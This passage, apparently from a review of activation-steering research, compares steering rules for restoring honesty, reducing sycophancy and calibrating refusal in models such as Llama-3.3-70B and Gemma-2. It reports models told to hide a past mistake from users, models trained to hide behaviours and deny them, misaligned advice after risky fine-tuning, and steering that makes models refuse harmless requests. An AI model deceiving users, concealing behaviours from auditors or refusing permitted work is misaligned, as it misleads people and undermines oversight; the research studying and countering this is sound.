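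A single direction may act on several kinds of sycophancy, though it could miss some. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had Gemma-2 agree with users out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but probes separated the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. The modes also shared a dominant direction, so one vector could act on all three. Removing the mode-specific directions changed the behaviour by less than 7%.

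### Restoring honesty under a malicious prompt

The most extensive behavioural tests come from steering whole layers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt describing a mistake it had made in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions. The affected user then asked about the mistake. A judge scored 112 replies for honesty from 0 to 100, counting a reply as dishonest if it left out the mistake.

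The unsteered model scored 24 with the malicious instruction and 93 with an honest one. The table compares the three steering rules on this test, on the MMLU exam and on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere.

| Rule | Honesty score | Honesty score, steering only the reply | MMLU (%) | MASK honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | – | 82.2 | 53.6 |
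| Fixed shift | 75 | 38 | about 69 | 77.1 |
| Target projection | 77 | 42 | 65.8 | 81.2 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 42 | 78.9 | 75.5 |

Target projection closed about three quarters of the gap in honesty between the malicious and honest prompts, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points. Mirror projection closed just over half the gap and lowered accuracy by about three points. The ranking was different in Qwen3.6-27B, where the fixed shift scored highest for honesty, at 80. Target projection changed that model's MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points.

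Steering only the generated tokens was much less effective. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. ITI usually steers only the answer, so it may have the same limitation, but nobody has run this comparison on attention heads.

The fixed shift was most damaging when used to steer away from toxicity. At a strength of 3, it raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0. In a separate sweep three layers higher, a judge comparing responses to ordinary instructions preferred the steered model's only 6% of the time at the same strength, where 50% would mean no loss. With target and mirror projection, the rate stayed near 50% at every strength.

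All three rules kept the replies honest over five turns of questioning. Repetition builds up in long conversations even without steering, and mirror projection added the least to it. In ten-turn conversations about distressing situations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed shift.

### Does the honesty carry over?

Herbster and colleagues used the same honesty direction in settings where dishonesty had other causes. In the game *Among Us*, impostors must deceive the crew to win. Steering both impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection.

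The paper attributes this to honesty rather than weaker play because it reports no measurable capability loss from either rule. But target projection lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the 95% could come from impostors who played worse. The result with mirror projection is therefore better evidence.

AuditBench uses models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator with honesty steering among its tools found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The benchmark's original honesty-steering tool had reached only 35% to 39%, so whether steering helps can depend on the data and rule used.

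The last test shows why honesty should be measured separately. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the direction from the original model.

| Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty (%) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| After risky fine-tuning | 46.2 | 40.7 |
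| With target projection | 79.4 | 24.2 |
| With mirror projection | 74.6 | 20.8 |

Steering made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. A model can state its views honestly and still give harmful advice. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, which suggests that one can extract it from a trusted version of a model and use it on a later one.

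### Refusing the right requests

A model can err by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. The head-steering experiments on refusal described earlier made models refuse harmless requests. They show that heads can control refusal, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on these experiments.

Some studies of steering whole layers and attention outputs measure both safety and helpfulness. *SafeSteer* (2025) steers the attention activations of a layer and scores unsafe replies, helpfulness and coherence separately. GPT-4 wrote its contrasting examples by changing each harmful question as little as possible to make it harmless, which helps separate harm from topic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that steer toward refusal only when the model's activations suggest a harmful request. It adds a second direction that leads the model to offer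 a safe alternative after refusing.

Studies cited by Herbster and colleagues found that steering for one trait can weaken unrelated safeguards. Darm and Riccardi (2025), in *Head-Specific Intervention Can Induce Misaligned AI Coordination in Large Language Models*, showed that steering attention heads can also push a model toward misaligned answers. Anyone who steers for honesty or politeness should therefore also retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

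### Would prompting or fine-tuning work better?

On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple prompts outperformed steering. Anthropic researchers later reported that steering made dishonest models only slightly more honest and that fine-tuning worked better. Herbster and colleagues, who describe both results, argue that much of the gap comes from poor training examples and a poor choice of layer. On MASK, their best rule cut dishonest answers by about 60%, compared with 15% in Anthropic's tests. Better data is a plausible explanation, but the two figures come from separate studies, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

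The baseline also favours prompting where it is possible, since an honest system prompt scored 93, well above any form of steering. Steering is more useful when someone else controls the prompt or when the dishonesty comes from training. The experiments don't compare steering with the natural alternative in such cases, a second instruction that tells the model to ignore the malicious one.

Neither prompting nor head steering was clearly better in the sycophancy experiments on heads. Prompting gave more accurate first answers, by 8.0 points in Gemma and 7.3 in Llama, while head steering gave more accurate second answers, by 5.5 points in Gemma and 1.1 in Llama. The researchers chose the steering settings from a grid of strengths and head counts but used a single fixed prompt, so trying a few other wordings might have changed the result.

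Fewer studies compare steering with fine-tuning, as Ostermann and colleagues point out, and the results can depend on the test. Llama2-7B-Chat ranked a true answer first on 59.6% of multiple-choice questions with LoFiT, which trains the vectors it adds to heads, and on 37.0% with REAL with untrained vectors. On written answers, REAL did better, with a combined score of 21.4 compared with 12.7 for LoFiT. LoFiT's training objective for TruthfulQA is close to what the multiple-choice test measures.

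Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly reduce sycophancy. Pandey trained two models to prefer answers that resist the user, which cut sycophancy by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B. The test didn't include a steered model, so the figures don't show whether fine-tuning or steering works better.

A fair comparison would give each method the same labelled examples and a similar tuning budget. Herbster and colleagues tested target projection at 80 layers and seven strengths, or 560 settings, so the search for a good prompt should be comparably thorough. Each method should then be tested on new questions, with the same minimum coherence and the same maximum loss of accuracy. The scoring should count right answers abandoned, wrong answers corrected, harmful requests accepted and harmless ones refused. The comparison should also include steering and prompting combined. Every method should be tested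 against the same threat. If an attacker writes the system prompt, the defender's prompt should be tested with the attacker's in place, and if the problem comes from fine-tuning, every method should start from the same fine-tuned model.
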